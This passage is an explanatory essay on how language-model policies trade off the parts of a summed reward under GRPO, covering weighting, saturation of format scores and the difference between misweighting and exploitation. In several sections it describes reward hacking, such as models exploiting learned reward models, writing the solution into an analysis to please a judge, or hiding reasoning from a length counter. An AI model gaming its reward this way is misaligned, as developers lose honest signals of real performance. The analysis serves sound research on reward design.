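# How policies trade off the parts of a summed reward, and what this reveals about exploitation

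## What is a composite reward, and how does a policy learn from it?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its output and adjusting the system to make high-scoring output more likely. Developers of language models apply it late in training, after the model has learned to write from a large body of text. The model gets a prompt, such as a maths problem, and produces a response. A program or a second model scores the response with a number, called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters slightly to increase the reward.

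Developers usually want a response to be correct, harmless, not too long, and written so that software can find the answer in it. They commonly score each of these separately and add up the scores to get a total, called a composite reward. A model can raise this total by getting better at any part, which may not be the one the developers cared about most.

Researchers call the model in training the policy. Mathematically it is a probability distribution: given a prompt x, it assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible response y. A rollout is one response sampled from that distribution. Sample the same prompt sixteen times and you will probably get sixteen different rollouts, some right and some wrong, and training works on the differences between them. For each rollout the composite reward is

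$$R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \cdots + w_n r_n$$

Each r is a component, a separately computed score for one property of the response. The training code multiplies each component by its weight, w, and adds the results. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of weighting as common practice. How much each component counts depends on its scale as well as its weight. In one of the paper's tasks, where a model learns to call outside software tools, the format score is either 0 or 1, while the correctness score runs from −3 to 3. With both weights at 1, correctness can move the total six times as far as format can.

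### What the components compute

A correctness check can be a few lines of code. An example in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for an open-source library for this kind of training, extracts the answer from a LaTeX box in the response and returns 1 if it matches the reference answer character for character and 0 otherwise. This check would mark 0.5 wrong if the reference answer were 1/2. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's technical report on its first reasoning models, describes a more forgiving check that uses parsers and an algebra package to put both answers into a standard form before comparing them, so equivalent expressions count as equal. For programming problems, Mistral's checker runs the submitted code on 20 randomly chosen tests, the same ones for every response in a group, and gives the reward only if the code passes all of them. Mistral also tried rewarding the fraction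 of tests passed. In a 250-step trial with a 24-billion-parameter model, training with this reward discarded three times less data, but the model scored 2% lower on a coding benchmark, so Mistral kept the all-or-nothing rule.

Format checks score the layout of a response. Typically, they require the model to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another. Hugging Face's sample code checks for this with a single text pattern, which accepts any text between the tags. In the manual's example, two responses both contain correct arithmetic, but the one with tags gets 1 and the one without gets 0.

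A composite reward can include length as a penalty on long responses or as a reward for hitting a target. *Train Long, Think Short* (2025) uses a target, and its reward is a weighted sum of scores for correctness, length and formatting. The length score rises to a maximum at a target number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), falls beyond it, and is zero past a hard cutoff. The target changes on a schedule during training.

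No short program can decide whether a response is safe, so developers train a model to do it. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek trained a safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled "safe" or "unsafe". It trained a second reward model, for helpfulness, on 66,000 pairs of responses in which another DeepSeek model had picked the better one. The safety model scores the whole response, including the reasoning, while the helpfulness model scores only the final summary.

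The last common kind of component is a judge, a language model that grades the response against written instructions. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Knowing What to Solve Before How*, combine judges with rule-based checks in a four-part reward for maths. They want the model to write an analysis of the problem, then a plan, then the solution. Correctness is the main term. A judge scores from 0 to 1 how well the plan follows the analysis, a tag check returns 0 or 1, and a rule-based penalty applies when the model starts calculating in the analysis. They added the penalty because a model could otherwise score well with the judge by writing the solution into the analysis, which any plan would easily match. I suspect many reward recipes gain terms this way, to stop the model from exploiting an existing term.

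A judge's score is often itself a weighted sum. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) defines the reward from a rubric (a list of criteria for a given prompt) as the weighted sum of the scores for each criterion. A composite reward that includes a rubric is therefore a sum within a sum, and the rubric's weights change from prompt to prompt.

String matches, test suites, tag patterns and token counts are exact checks, so anyone can read the code and see why a response got its score. Safety classifiers, preference models and judges generalize from examples or from their own training, and they can be wrong in ways that nobody wrote down. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Fudan University, argues that every evaluator, even an exact one, is a simplified substitute for what developers want. A maths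 checker reads only the final answer, so a lucky guess with invented reasoning gets the same reward as a sound derivation. A learned preference model reduces many people's judgements to one number, and an AI judge passes on its own biases. But developers can find an exact check's blind spots by reading its code, whereas a learned evaluator's blind spots tend to appear during training. *DeepSeek-R1* used no neural reward models on reasoning tasks because DeepSeek had observed that large-scale training exploits them.

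### How a score becomes an update

The method that turns rewards into parameter changes is the policy gradient. For a single prompt x, it is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,A(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and J for the expected reward. The term ∇log π(y | x) is the direction in which to change the parameters to make response y more likely. The size of A(y) scales the change, and a negative A(y) reverses it, making y less likely. In the oldest version, REINFORCE, A is simply the reward. This works but is noisy, because if every reward is positive, every update makes the sampled response more likely, and only the size of the update distinguishes good responses from bad ones. Subtracting an average reward fixes this by making responses that score above the average more likely and those below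 it less likely. The direction of the update, averaged over many samples, stays the same.

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, takes that average from the policy's own attempts at the same prompt. It samples a group of G rollouts, scores each one, and computes for rollout i the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the group's rewards spread. To train R1-Zero, the first model in its report, DeepSeek sampled 16 rollouts for each of 32 prompts at every step. The full algorithm also limits how far a single update can move the policy, and DeepSeek's version adds a small penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. Neither changes how the components combine.

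Take a group of four rollouts and two components, correctness and format, each worth 0 or 1 and each with weight 1.

| Rollout | Correctness | Format | Total R | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1.41 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |

The mean total is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.71. (Some code divides by G − 1 rather than G when computing the standard deviation, which shrinks the advantages of A and D to ±1.22 and changes nothing else.) Training makes rollout A more likely and D less likely. B has the right answer without the tags, and C has the tags around a wrong answer. Both get an advantage of zero, so the policy learns nothing from this group about which of the two is better.

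With weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for format, the totals become 1.0, 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and the advantages become +1.10, +0.88, −0.88 and −1.10. B now gets an upward push nearly as strong as A's, and C gets a downward push nearly as strong as D's.

In the usual implementation, every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. If a rollout solves an algebra problem and scores well, the decisive step gets the same credit as the closing tag, and only comparison across many groups shows which tokens helped earn the reward. If all the rollouts in a group have the same total reward, their advantages are zero and the group contributes nothing to the reward-driven update. Mistral filters out such groups before each training step.

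### One recipe with its numbers

Few technical reports print the weights they used. *Magistral* does, for training on maths and code.

| Component | What earns or costs reward | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Format | One pair of reasoning tags, plus a boxed answer (maths) or a code block (code) | +0.1; any failure makes the whole reward 0 |
| Correctness | Answer matches the reference, or code passes all tests | +0.9 |
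| Length | Response comes close to the maximum length | 0 down to −0.1 |
| Language | A classifier finds the problem, reasoning and answer in the same language | +0.1 |

A response can earn at most 1.1. A wrong answer in the right format and language still earns 0.2, a little under a fifth of the maximum. Passing the format rule adds to the reward, and a response that fails it receives no further grading. Rollout B in the example above, which is correct but badly formatted, would therefore score 0 under Mistral's rule.

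The length penalty is zero up to a threshold and then grows linearly to −0.1 at the maximum permitted length. Mistral raised that threshold twice while training its larger model, from 16,000 to 24,000 and then to 32,000 tokens, to leave room for longer reasoning. It added the 0.1 language bonus because responses in preliminary runs without it often mixed English, Chinese and Russian words. Mistral also translated a tenth of its English problems into six other languages, and reports that these two changes were enough to make the model follow the user's language closely. So a component worth a ninth of the correctness reward visibly changed behaviour, at least in this one production run.

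*DeepSeek-R1*, published five months earlier, uses a simpler sum. R1-Zero's reward weights accuracy and format equally. For R1 itself, DeepSeek added a language score equal to the proportion of words in the reasoning that belong to the target language. A later stage mixed in general prompts, scored by the learned reward models, and DeepSeek writes the total reward for that stage as the sum of reasoning, general and language rewards. The general reward is either a helpfulness score or a safety score, depending on which set the prompt comes from. Since GRPO compares rollouts for the same prompt, it never compares a helpfulness score directly with a safety score. The two trade off only indirectly, through updates to the same parameters.

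DeepSeek's later recipes keep the same kinds of reward component but combine them differently. For reasoning and agent tasks, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) lists an outcome reward, a length penalty and a language-consistency reward, without giving their weights. For general tasks, it replaces the fixed reward models with a judge that has a separate rubric for each prompt. It also stops dividing by the standard deviation, so the advantage is the reward minus the group mean. DeepSeek also trained an experimental variant on reasoning data alone, with a weaker length penalty, to explore longer thinking.

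*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops the earlier stage that mixed all domains in one run of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek instead trains separate specialists with GRPO, each on rewards for its own domain, and applies a different length penalty for each of three reasoning modes, from quick replies to exhaustive deliberation. For tasks that are hard to verify, the model being trained also judges answers using a rubric, and reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its answers. A single student model then learns to imitate more than ten specialists on text that the student itself generates. This training objective is still a weighted sum, but its terms are now the student's distances from its teachers.

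### What reaches the update and what stays in the log

Standard GRPO combines a rollout's component rewards into one number before it computes any advantage, however many components there are. In the code on NVIDIA's *DLER GDPO* project page, one line multiplies each rollout's component scores by their weights and adds them, and every later line works on the sums. Hugging Face's library does the same by default, with all weights at 1 unless the user sets them, but it can also normalize each component separately before adding.

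The training log still tracks each component separately. At each logging step, the library records the mean and standard deviation of every reward function's scores, along with the mean and spread of the weighted total. Developers can therefore plot a curve for each component, as Liu and colleagues do for format and correctness.

Those averages don't show how the two scores are paired across the rollouts in a group. In the four-rollout example, correctness and format both average 0.5. They would also average 0.5 if two rollouts were correct without the tags and the other two had the tags around wrong answers. With equal weights, all four totals would be 1, every advantage would be zero, and the group would produce no update. The missing signal would show up in the share of samples from groups with zero spread, which the library logs separately, rather than in either component's curve.

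## What trade-off does a weighted sum ask for?

Component averages hide how scores pair up within a group, but they are all anyone needs to work out which policy a weighted sum ranks highest. The average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, so

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = w_1\,\mathbb{E}[r_1] + \cdots + w_n\,\mathbb{E}[r_n]$$

and two policies with the same component averages tie, however differently they behave. Suppose for now that training always finds the policy with the highest average total, and ignore how long that takes. The weights then act as prices. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, give the example of a mine. Each component is the number of kilos of one mineral, each weight is that mineral's price per kilo, and the total is the value of everything the mine produces. In the same way, if correctness has weight 1 and shortness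 has weight 0.25, four short responses are worth one correct response.

### Weights as exchange rates

Take an invented model that can answer maths questions in two styles. Its careful answers are correct 70% of the time and short enough to earn the length score 20% of the time. Its brief answers are correct 50% of the time and always short. With correctness weighted 1 and length weighted w, the average totals are

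$$\text{careful: } 0.7 + 0.2w \qquad\qquad \text{brief: } 0.5 + w$$

Brief answers score higher when 0.8w exceeds 0.2, that is, when w is above 0.25. At equal weights, brief answers average 1.5 and careful ones 0.9. Even brief answers that were never correct would average 1.0 and still score higher than careful ones. A developer who leaves both weights at 1 has asked for the loss of accuracy, probably without meaning to.

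The best policy changes abruptly at a weight of 0.25. Just below that weight, it always answers carefully and gets 70% right. Just above, it always answers briefly and gets 50% right. Mixing the two styles never earns more total reward than using the better one alone, so no weight makes a policy that gets 60% right the unique best policy. *SURF* (2026), a method for choosing weights, addresses a milder form of this problem, in which runs with different weights sample the possible compromises unevenly.

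A policy that can tell easy questions from hard ones can choose when to be brief. If a brief answer raises the brevity score by 0.8 on every question, the policy should answer briefly wherever this lowers the chance of being correct by less than 0.8w. At w = 0.25, it should give brief answers where brevity lowers accuracy by less than 20 percentage points and careful answers elsewhere. As w rises, the policy gives brief answers to harder questions too, so average accuracy declines more gradually than if it treated all questions alike.

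The same arithmetic works on published rewards, including those without explicit weights. Chawla, Salvi and Baidya (2026), in *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO*, trained two small Qwen models on grade-school word problems with a reward that adds four scores. The ranges of these scores set the trade-offs. A correct answer earns 4.0, a wrong answer within 10% of the right one earns 1.5, and an answer that the checker cannot read loses 0.5. Format earns up to 1.5, a complete pair of answer tags adds 1.0, and using more than four calculation steps adds another 1.0.

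| Response | Correctness | Format | Answer tags | Steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, fully formatted | 4.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 7.5 |
| Within 10%, fully formatted | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Correct, no tags or step markers | 4.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 4.1 |
| Wrong, fully formatted | 0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.5 |

The paper calculates the totals of 7.5 and 4.1, and the other two follow from its rules. A bare correct answer scores only 0.6 points more than a perfectly formatted wrong one, and 0.9 points less than a formatted near miss. If the right answer is 50, a well-formatted 47 scores higher than a bare 50. A fully formatted answer with probability p of being correct, and no credit for near misses, averages 3.5 + 4p. That equals 4.1 when p is 0.15, so a formatted guess with a 15% chance of being right earns the same on average as a bare answer that is certainly right.

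This isn't necessarily harmful. Tags don't stop a model from calculating correctly, and a policy that can do both scores 7.5. The larger of the two models already averaged about 6.8 at the fifth training step. The exchange rate matters only where more of one component means less of another, for instance if a weaker model made more mistakes when it had to fill in the template. Mistral's all-or-nothing format rule for *Magistral* ranks a correct answer without the required format below a well-formatted wrong one, which can be sensible when software has to find the answer.

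### The crash rates implied by driving rewards

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, used this kind of arithmetic to check rewards for self-driving cars. They compared a car that stays parked, one that crashes halfway to its destination, and one that arrives. Suppose a reward scores these 0, −9 and 1. Driving and staying parked are then equally good when nine trips succeed for every one that ends in a crash. The crashed trip covers only half the distance, so this is one collision per 9.5 trip lengths, or every 95 kilometres if a full trip is 10 kilometres. Anyone can compare this distance with how far human drivers travel between collisions.

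Knox and colleagues found enough detail to do the calculation for nine published reward functions. Seven of them scored the crash above staying parked. Even the strictest of the nine scored driving above staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. The figures for human drivers are rough estimates, but a factor of 2,000 leaves plenty of room for error. One of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

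Researchers presumably did not believe these trade-offs were right. Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had adjusted them by trial and error until the trained car behaved acceptably. This method gives designers a reason to keep the collision penalty low, because the car drives badly early in training and a realistic penalty can teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a low penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. They also suggest expressing every component in money, which would make the weights unnecessary. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020.

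They also warn in their checklist against counting one outcome under two headings. The reward used by Chawla and colleagues counts the answer tags twice, once within the format score and once as a separate component, so the tags' total weight is higher than either entry shows.

### Balanced options that no weights select

Some compromises never maximize a weighted sum, whatever positive weights the designer chooses. For a medical question that carries some risk, a full answer might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a refusal 0 and 1, and a cautious partial answer 0.4 on both. All three are on the Pareto front, meaning that no available alternative is at least as good on every component and better on at least one. A designer might reasonably want the partial answer.

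If helpfulness has weight w and safety has weight 1 − w, the full answer scores w, the refusal scores 1 − w, and the partial answer scores 0.4. Either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so the partial answer never scores highest. On a graph with one component on each axis, outcomes with equal totals lie on a straight line whose slope is set by the weights. The best outcome is the last available point the line touches as it moves outward. The partial answer lies below the line joining the full answer and the refusal, so the moving line always touches one of those two last. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, give this explanation for any number of components and conclude that fixed weights miss every part of the front that curves inward.

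*Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) showed this effect by testing several methods on a version of Deep-Sea Treasure whose front curves inward. In this small grid game, a submarine trades time against the value of the treasure it collects. Learning with the weighted sum had difficulty finding the solutions on the inward curve. Learning with a Chebyshev score, which depends mainly on an outcome's largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point, found several of them. A learning method that tracks the whole front found most.

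A policy can, however, give the full answer half the time and refuse the other half, which averages (0.5, 0.5) and beats the partial answer on both components. Roijers and colleagues show that, in general, if only averages matter and the policy may randomize, the policies that weighted sums select, together with mixtures of them, are enough to match or beat all others. Lu and colleagues argue that language models are especially prone to the problem because averages depend on a network's parameters in a complicated, non-convex way. That may make some mixtures hard to reach in training, but it does not by itself make the set of achievable averages non-convex. A weighted sum also gives no reason to settle on the even mixture, since at equal weights always answering, always refusing and every mixture of the two all score 0.5.

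Whether the mixture is acceptable depends on who lives with the outcome. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, contrast a company that processes thousands of videos a day, and cares about average speed and power use, with a patient who goes through a treatment once. The company can value the average outcome. The patient needs the average value of individual outcomes, and the two can differ whenever value is not a plain weighted sum. Suppose a medical answer is only as good as its weaker score:

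| Policy | Average scores | Equal-weight total | Weaker of the two averages | Average of each response's weaker score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the full answer | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Always a refusal | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin flip between them | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always the partial answer | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The coin flip is best on average but worthless when each response is judged separately, because every user gets either an unsafe answer or no help. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) makes the same point with a commuter who has to be at work on time and so needs every journey to be punctual, not just a good average journey time.

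Sometimes the uneven policy is the better one. Knox and colleagues compare two ride services, one that always drops its passenger off halfway and one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Both average 50% progress, so a reward for progress scores them equally. They say they would much prefer the service that cancels. In both examples, the averages leave out something the user cares about.

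Since the training code scores every rollout separately, a designer can write the response-by-response version directly, for example by rewarding the smaller of the two scores instead of their sum, so that the partial answer earns the higher reward. But nonlinear formulas have their own difficulties. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explored them in PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, by combining the objectives' training losses with nonlinear functions. These could in theory reach the inward-curving parts of the front, but one attempted fix introduced more variance than PPO's limits on each update could control.

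### Wanted compromise, misweighting or exploitation

Economists met the problem of rewarding what is easy to measure long before language models. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss proposals to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Tests measure basic skills fairly well and curiosity or creative thinking hardly at all. Time is limited, so pay for test results can draw teaching away from whatever the tests miss. In their model a worker divides effort between tasks, and the employer chooses how much to pay for each unit of measured performance. When the first task has an exact measure and the second has none, the best rate of pay is

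$$\alpha = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

B₁ is the value of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the value of a little more effort on the unmeasured one. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂, which comes from the worker's costs, is the amount of unmeasured effort that each extra unit of measured effort displaces. If an hour of drill displaces an hour of discussion and the two are equally valuable, the right bonus for test scores is zero. If the tasks support each other, the ratio is negative and the bonus should exceed B₁. A good weight for a measured component therefore depends on what it displaces, including things that no component measures.

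Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove a more extreme result about a building contractor. If the work is worthless without some unmeasured care, and the contractor will do a certain amount of work without a bonus, then the best contract pays a fixed wage, even when finishing on time is measurable and the contractor doesn't mind risk. The analogy with language models is limited, because a policy has no personal reason to limit its effort and a constant reward would teach it nothing. But a response has limited room, and filling it with one rewarded property can displace an unrewarded one.

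Schools also show that one score rising while another falls can mean different things. Suppose test results go up and classroom discussion goes down. If the school was willing to accept less discussion in return for more drill, this is the trade-off it wanted. If it valued discussion more highly than its bonus scheme implied, the scheme was misweighted, and the pupils learned basic skills but lost too much discussion. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a ninth-grade teacher in South Carolina who passed test answers to pupils in 1989 to improve the teacher's own performance rating. That is exploitation, because the scores went up without the pupils gaining the skills the test was meant to measure.

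The term "misweighting" comes from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), which uses it for a training reward that contains the same goals as the true reward but gives them the wrong relative importance. The paper distinguishes misweighting from an ontological error, where the reward uses a different measure for the same concept, and from a scope error, where it measures the right thing in too small an area. It uses "reward hacking" for the harm that results from any of the three. Distinguishing misweighting from exploitation is useful because changing a number can fix a wrong weight, while a component that rewards the wrong thing usually needs a better check.

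Pan and colleagues built nine faulty rewards for four simulators, covering road traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game, and trained policies of different sizes on them. One of the four misweighted rewards and four of the five rewards with an ontological or scope error led to policies with a low true reward. Nine hand-built cases are too few to establish a rate, and none involved a language model. Some of the rewards the researchers classed as harmless may also cause harm with longer training. One of these was an Atari reward that gave too little weight to smooth movement, but in a separate test of longer training on such a reward, the true reward rose at first and then fell.

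So a wrong reward does not always produce a bad policy. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) gives some theoretical reasons. A reward error hardly matters on outputs that the starting policy almost never produces. An error can even help by withholding credit from mediocre outputs that would otherwise hold the policy back. The proofs cover a simplified policy with a single prompt and exact gradients. The paper also shows that credit for partly correct outputs can hurt training when the starting policy is noticeably more likely to produce them than fully correct ones. The 1.5 points for a near miss in the word-problem reward could have this effect.

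A formula from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) helps to locate exploitation. It splits a learned reward into two parts,

$$r = c\,q + (1-c)\,s$$

where q is how acceptable the response really is, s is a feature that the reward pays for but that has no real tie to acceptability, and c lies between 0 and 1. The same split works for a single component. If a length or safety score rises because q has risen, the policy has delivered the property, and any complaint must be about its price. If the rise is all in s, the policy has exploited the component. The paper gives a small example in which training lowers the true rate of acceptable responses even though the reward had looked predictive.

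One of the traffic experiments by Pan and colleagues complicates the distinction. A policy controls a car merging onto a busy highway. The true reward favours short journeys and gentle acceleration, but the training reward replaces journey time with average speed. Small networks learned to merge, while larger ones stopped the car on the ramp and left it there. The highway traffic no longer had to slow down, so average speed rose, but average journey time also rose because the passengers on the ramp never reached their destinations.

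The word exploitation fits here because speed was in the reward as a proxy for short journeys, and the policy raised speed while making journeys longer. The speed reading was accurate, and the traffic really did move faster. Knox and colleagues object to terms like "reward hacking" in such cases because using them blames the learner for correctly optimizing a flawed formula, but calling the behavior exploitation need not imply blame. New weights would probably not have helped, since the only other goal was gentle acceleration and a parked car does not accelerate.

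If the reward kept speed and added journey time with a very small weight, the policy might park the car again. This time the fault would be misweighting, because a larger weight on journey time would get the car moving. Since the same behaviour can result from different faults, classifying the failure requires more than watching the car. It also requires knowing what each component stands for and measuring that separately.

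The insulin experiment raises the different problem of whose goals count. Its training reward considered only health risk, and larger networks lowered the risk of dangerously low blood sugar by giving more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so one avoided visit pays for about 4,200 units. At those prices, the safer treatment cost more overall. A patient with good insurance might consider that the right compromise. For a patient who has to choose the cheapest treatment, the reward effectively gave zero weight to a cost that matters.

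The two-style maths model can end up in any of the three positions. At equal weights it answers briefly and loses 20 points of accuracy. A developer running a cheap, high-volume service may want that, and one who doesn't can lower the length weight below 0.25, so that careful answers again get the higher total reward. But if the model had got its length score by moving its reasoning into a part of the response that the token counter skips, the responses would be as long as before, and a lower weight would only reduce the reward for doing this.

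## Why does the easiest component usually saturate first?

A weighted sum ranks finished policies, but training approaches the best one in hundreds of small steps, and the components rarely improve at the same speed. Even with equal weights, the format or length score often reaches its maximum early in a run, while correctness has hardly risen or has fallen.

A component is saturated when its average lies at or near its maximum. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, measure this with the ratio

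$$s = \frac{\text{batch average} - \text{minimum}}{\text{maximum} - \text{minimum}}$$

The remainder, 1 − s, is the headroom. If a correctness score runs from −3 to 3 and averages 1.5, then s is 0.75 and the headroom is 0.25. Wang and colleagues warn that training may not be able to gain all of it. If a tenth of the reference answers are wrong, for instance, a policy that solves every problem still has headroom.

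### The push on a pass-or-fail component

The simplest model of the process has two pass-or-fail components, each controlled by its own logit. A logit is a number θ that the model converts into a probability, here the probability p of passing, through p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The component contributes wp to the average reward. The policy gradient moves θ in proportion to the effect that a small change in θ has on this contribution:

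$$\frac{d(wp)}{d\theta} = w\,p\,(1-p)$$

The policy learns only from responses it samples, so it needs some passes to reinforce, which explains the factor p. It also needs failures to compare them with, which explains the factor 1 − p. Two random rollouts get different scores on the component with probability 2p(1 − p), so the push is proportional to that probability.

Suppose the starting policy gets the format right half the time and the answer right 2% of the time. At equal weights, the push on format is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the push on correctness is 0.02 × 0.98, or about 0.02. Format gets almost 13 times the push. (These figures leave out the division by the group's standard deviation, which narrows the gap and belongs to the next section.)

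A given change in θ also changes p less when p is near 0 or 1, so the pass rate itself rises at the speed w p²(1 − p)². Adding up the time from a starting rate p₀ to a later rate p₁ gives

$$T = \frac{1}{w}\left[\,2\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1}{1-p} - \frac{1}{p}\,\right]_{p_0}^{p_1}$$

Format takes 13.3 units of time to get from 0.5 to 0.9. Correctness takes 70.0 units to get from 0.02 to 0.9, about 5.3 times as long. When format reaches 90%, correctness has risen only from 2% to 2.7%. The delay depends heavily on where correctness starts:

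| Starting rate of correctness | Initial push | Time to reach 0.9, relative to format |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.21 | 1.3 times |
| 10% | 0.09 | 2 times |
| 2% | 0.02 | 5.3 times |
| 1% | 0.01 | 9.1 times |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 77 times |

At low starting rates the term 1/p dominates, so halving the rate comes close to doubling the wait.

*Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) derives the same factor for sums of components and compares it with supervised learning, where the model is shown the right answer and trained to make it more likely. In supervised learning the push is 1 − p, which is largest for whatever the model fails at most. In the example, correctness would get a push of 0.98 and format 0.5. Correctness would then take only about 1.5 times as long as format, so the long delay comes from making the policy find its own successes.

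A real language model has billions of shared parameters instead of one logit per component. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proves a weaker result that does cover such models. For any prompt, the size of the expected gradient is at most a constant times the 2/3 power of the reward's standard deviation. The constant depends on the response length and the network. If nearly all likely responses earn the same reward, the model therefore learns almost nothing from the prompt, however poor that reward is. The result is only an upper limit, so it doesn't guarantee fast learning when rewards vary widely.

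They also checked whether unlucky sampling could explain the slowness, using small classification tasks with so few possible outputs that they could calculate the gradient exactly. At first, each training example had several acceptable labels. The later reward favoured a single label, which for some examples was one the model had never learned to give. Reinforcement learning could not achieve a high reward on those examples in reasonable time, while supervised learning did so quickly. Since the gradients were exact, even unlimited sampling would not remove the delay.

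### Groups without a correct answer

In practice, training estimates the push from a small group of rollouts. If each rollout has a 2% chance of being correct, the probability that all 16 in a group are wrong is 0.98¹⁶, or about 72%. Any differences in total reward within those groups come from format alone, and a group of 16 will almost always contain both well-formatted and badly formatted responses. So in nearly three quarters of the groups, the whole reward-driven update goes to format.

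This is mostly the same small push seen another way, not an extra penalty. If the advantage is the reward minus the group mean, the average push over all groups is p(1 − p) × (1 − 1/G), where p is the success rate and G is the group size. With 16 rollouts per group, the finite group size reduces the average push by only a sixteenth, but the push on correctness comes in occasional bursts and is otherwise zero. Small groups lose more if the advantage is also divided by the standard deviation. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculate that for a prompt with a 5% success rate, a group of eight then delivers only 54% of the push of a very large group.

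An average also hides differences in success rate between prompts. Bay and Yearick analysed 215,608 maths problems, each of which Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times. The model never solved 4.0% of them and solved 7.2% every time. From the success rates, they calculated that a group's answers would be all correct or all wrong in 44% of groups with eight rollouts, 32% with 16 and 17% with 64. Drawing groups from the recorded attempts gave 43% and 30% for the two smaller sizes. These figures describe one fixed model and would change as it learned.

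*Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls the problems with almost no successful rollouts a dead zone. Ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% of the paper's hard problems with 16 attempts at each. But in the sparse-reward experiments of *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), the share of groups with no success fell as the policy improved, though GRPO left more such groups than the paper's own method did. When a problem has some chance of success, groups like these slow early training but don't block it permanently.

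*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a strong correlation (r = −0.86) between the share of problems with no correct rollout and a model's relative performance. This is weak evidence that having no correct rollouts on a problem causes poor results, since a worse model will fail completely on more problems anyway.

The same thing happens at the top of the scale. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, points out that pass-or-fail rewards drive every group towards all right answers on easy prompts and all wrong answers on hard ones. Once a format check saturates, the answers in a group rarely differ on it, so its effect on the update shrinks. In the two-logit model, correctness gets most of the update only at this point.

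### How the slower component can lose ground

With separate logits, correctness improves slowly but never gets worse. It can fall only if the components share parameters so that some changes help one and hurt the other. Schaul and colleagues studied this in a tiny problem with two situations and two actions, where each situation has a different correct action. Their policy has one parameter for each situation and a third that favours the same action in both. Raising the shared parameter helps in one situation and hurts in the other.

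Write J₁ and J₂ for the two success rates and g for J(1 − J). With equal weights, the first success rate changes at the speed

$$\frac{dJ_1}{dt} = 2g_1^2 - g_1 g_2$$

The first term comes from the first component's own learning and the second from interference. The first component gets worse whenever g₂ is more than twice g₁. If J₁ is correctness, starting at 2%, and J₂ is format, starting at 50%, then g₂ is 0.25 and twice g₁ is about 0.04, so correctness falls from the start. Solving the two equations together shows that correctness drops to about 0.8% by the time format reaches 90%. It starts to rise only after format has passed 99%. By then correctness is near 0.3%, where it improves even more slowly than it would from 2%.

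Schaul and colleagues use the term "winner-take-all" for a state where only one component improves. The total reward plateaus once the fast component has finished, because the slow one has hardly begun. In simulations with eight components that all interfered with one another, most learning curves eventually became staircases, with the policy learning one component at a time and each plateau lasting exponentially longer than the last. Training a separate network for each component removed the effect. So did learning from uniformly random actions, because the data then no longer depended on what the policy already did well.

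These are toy problems, and the paper notes that plateaus are far from universal in larger systems. Each component in the paper is also success in a different situation, while a composite reward scores the same response several times. The equations show the possible effects of interference, but whether two components of a language model's reward interfere has to be measured.

### Equal weights on competition maths

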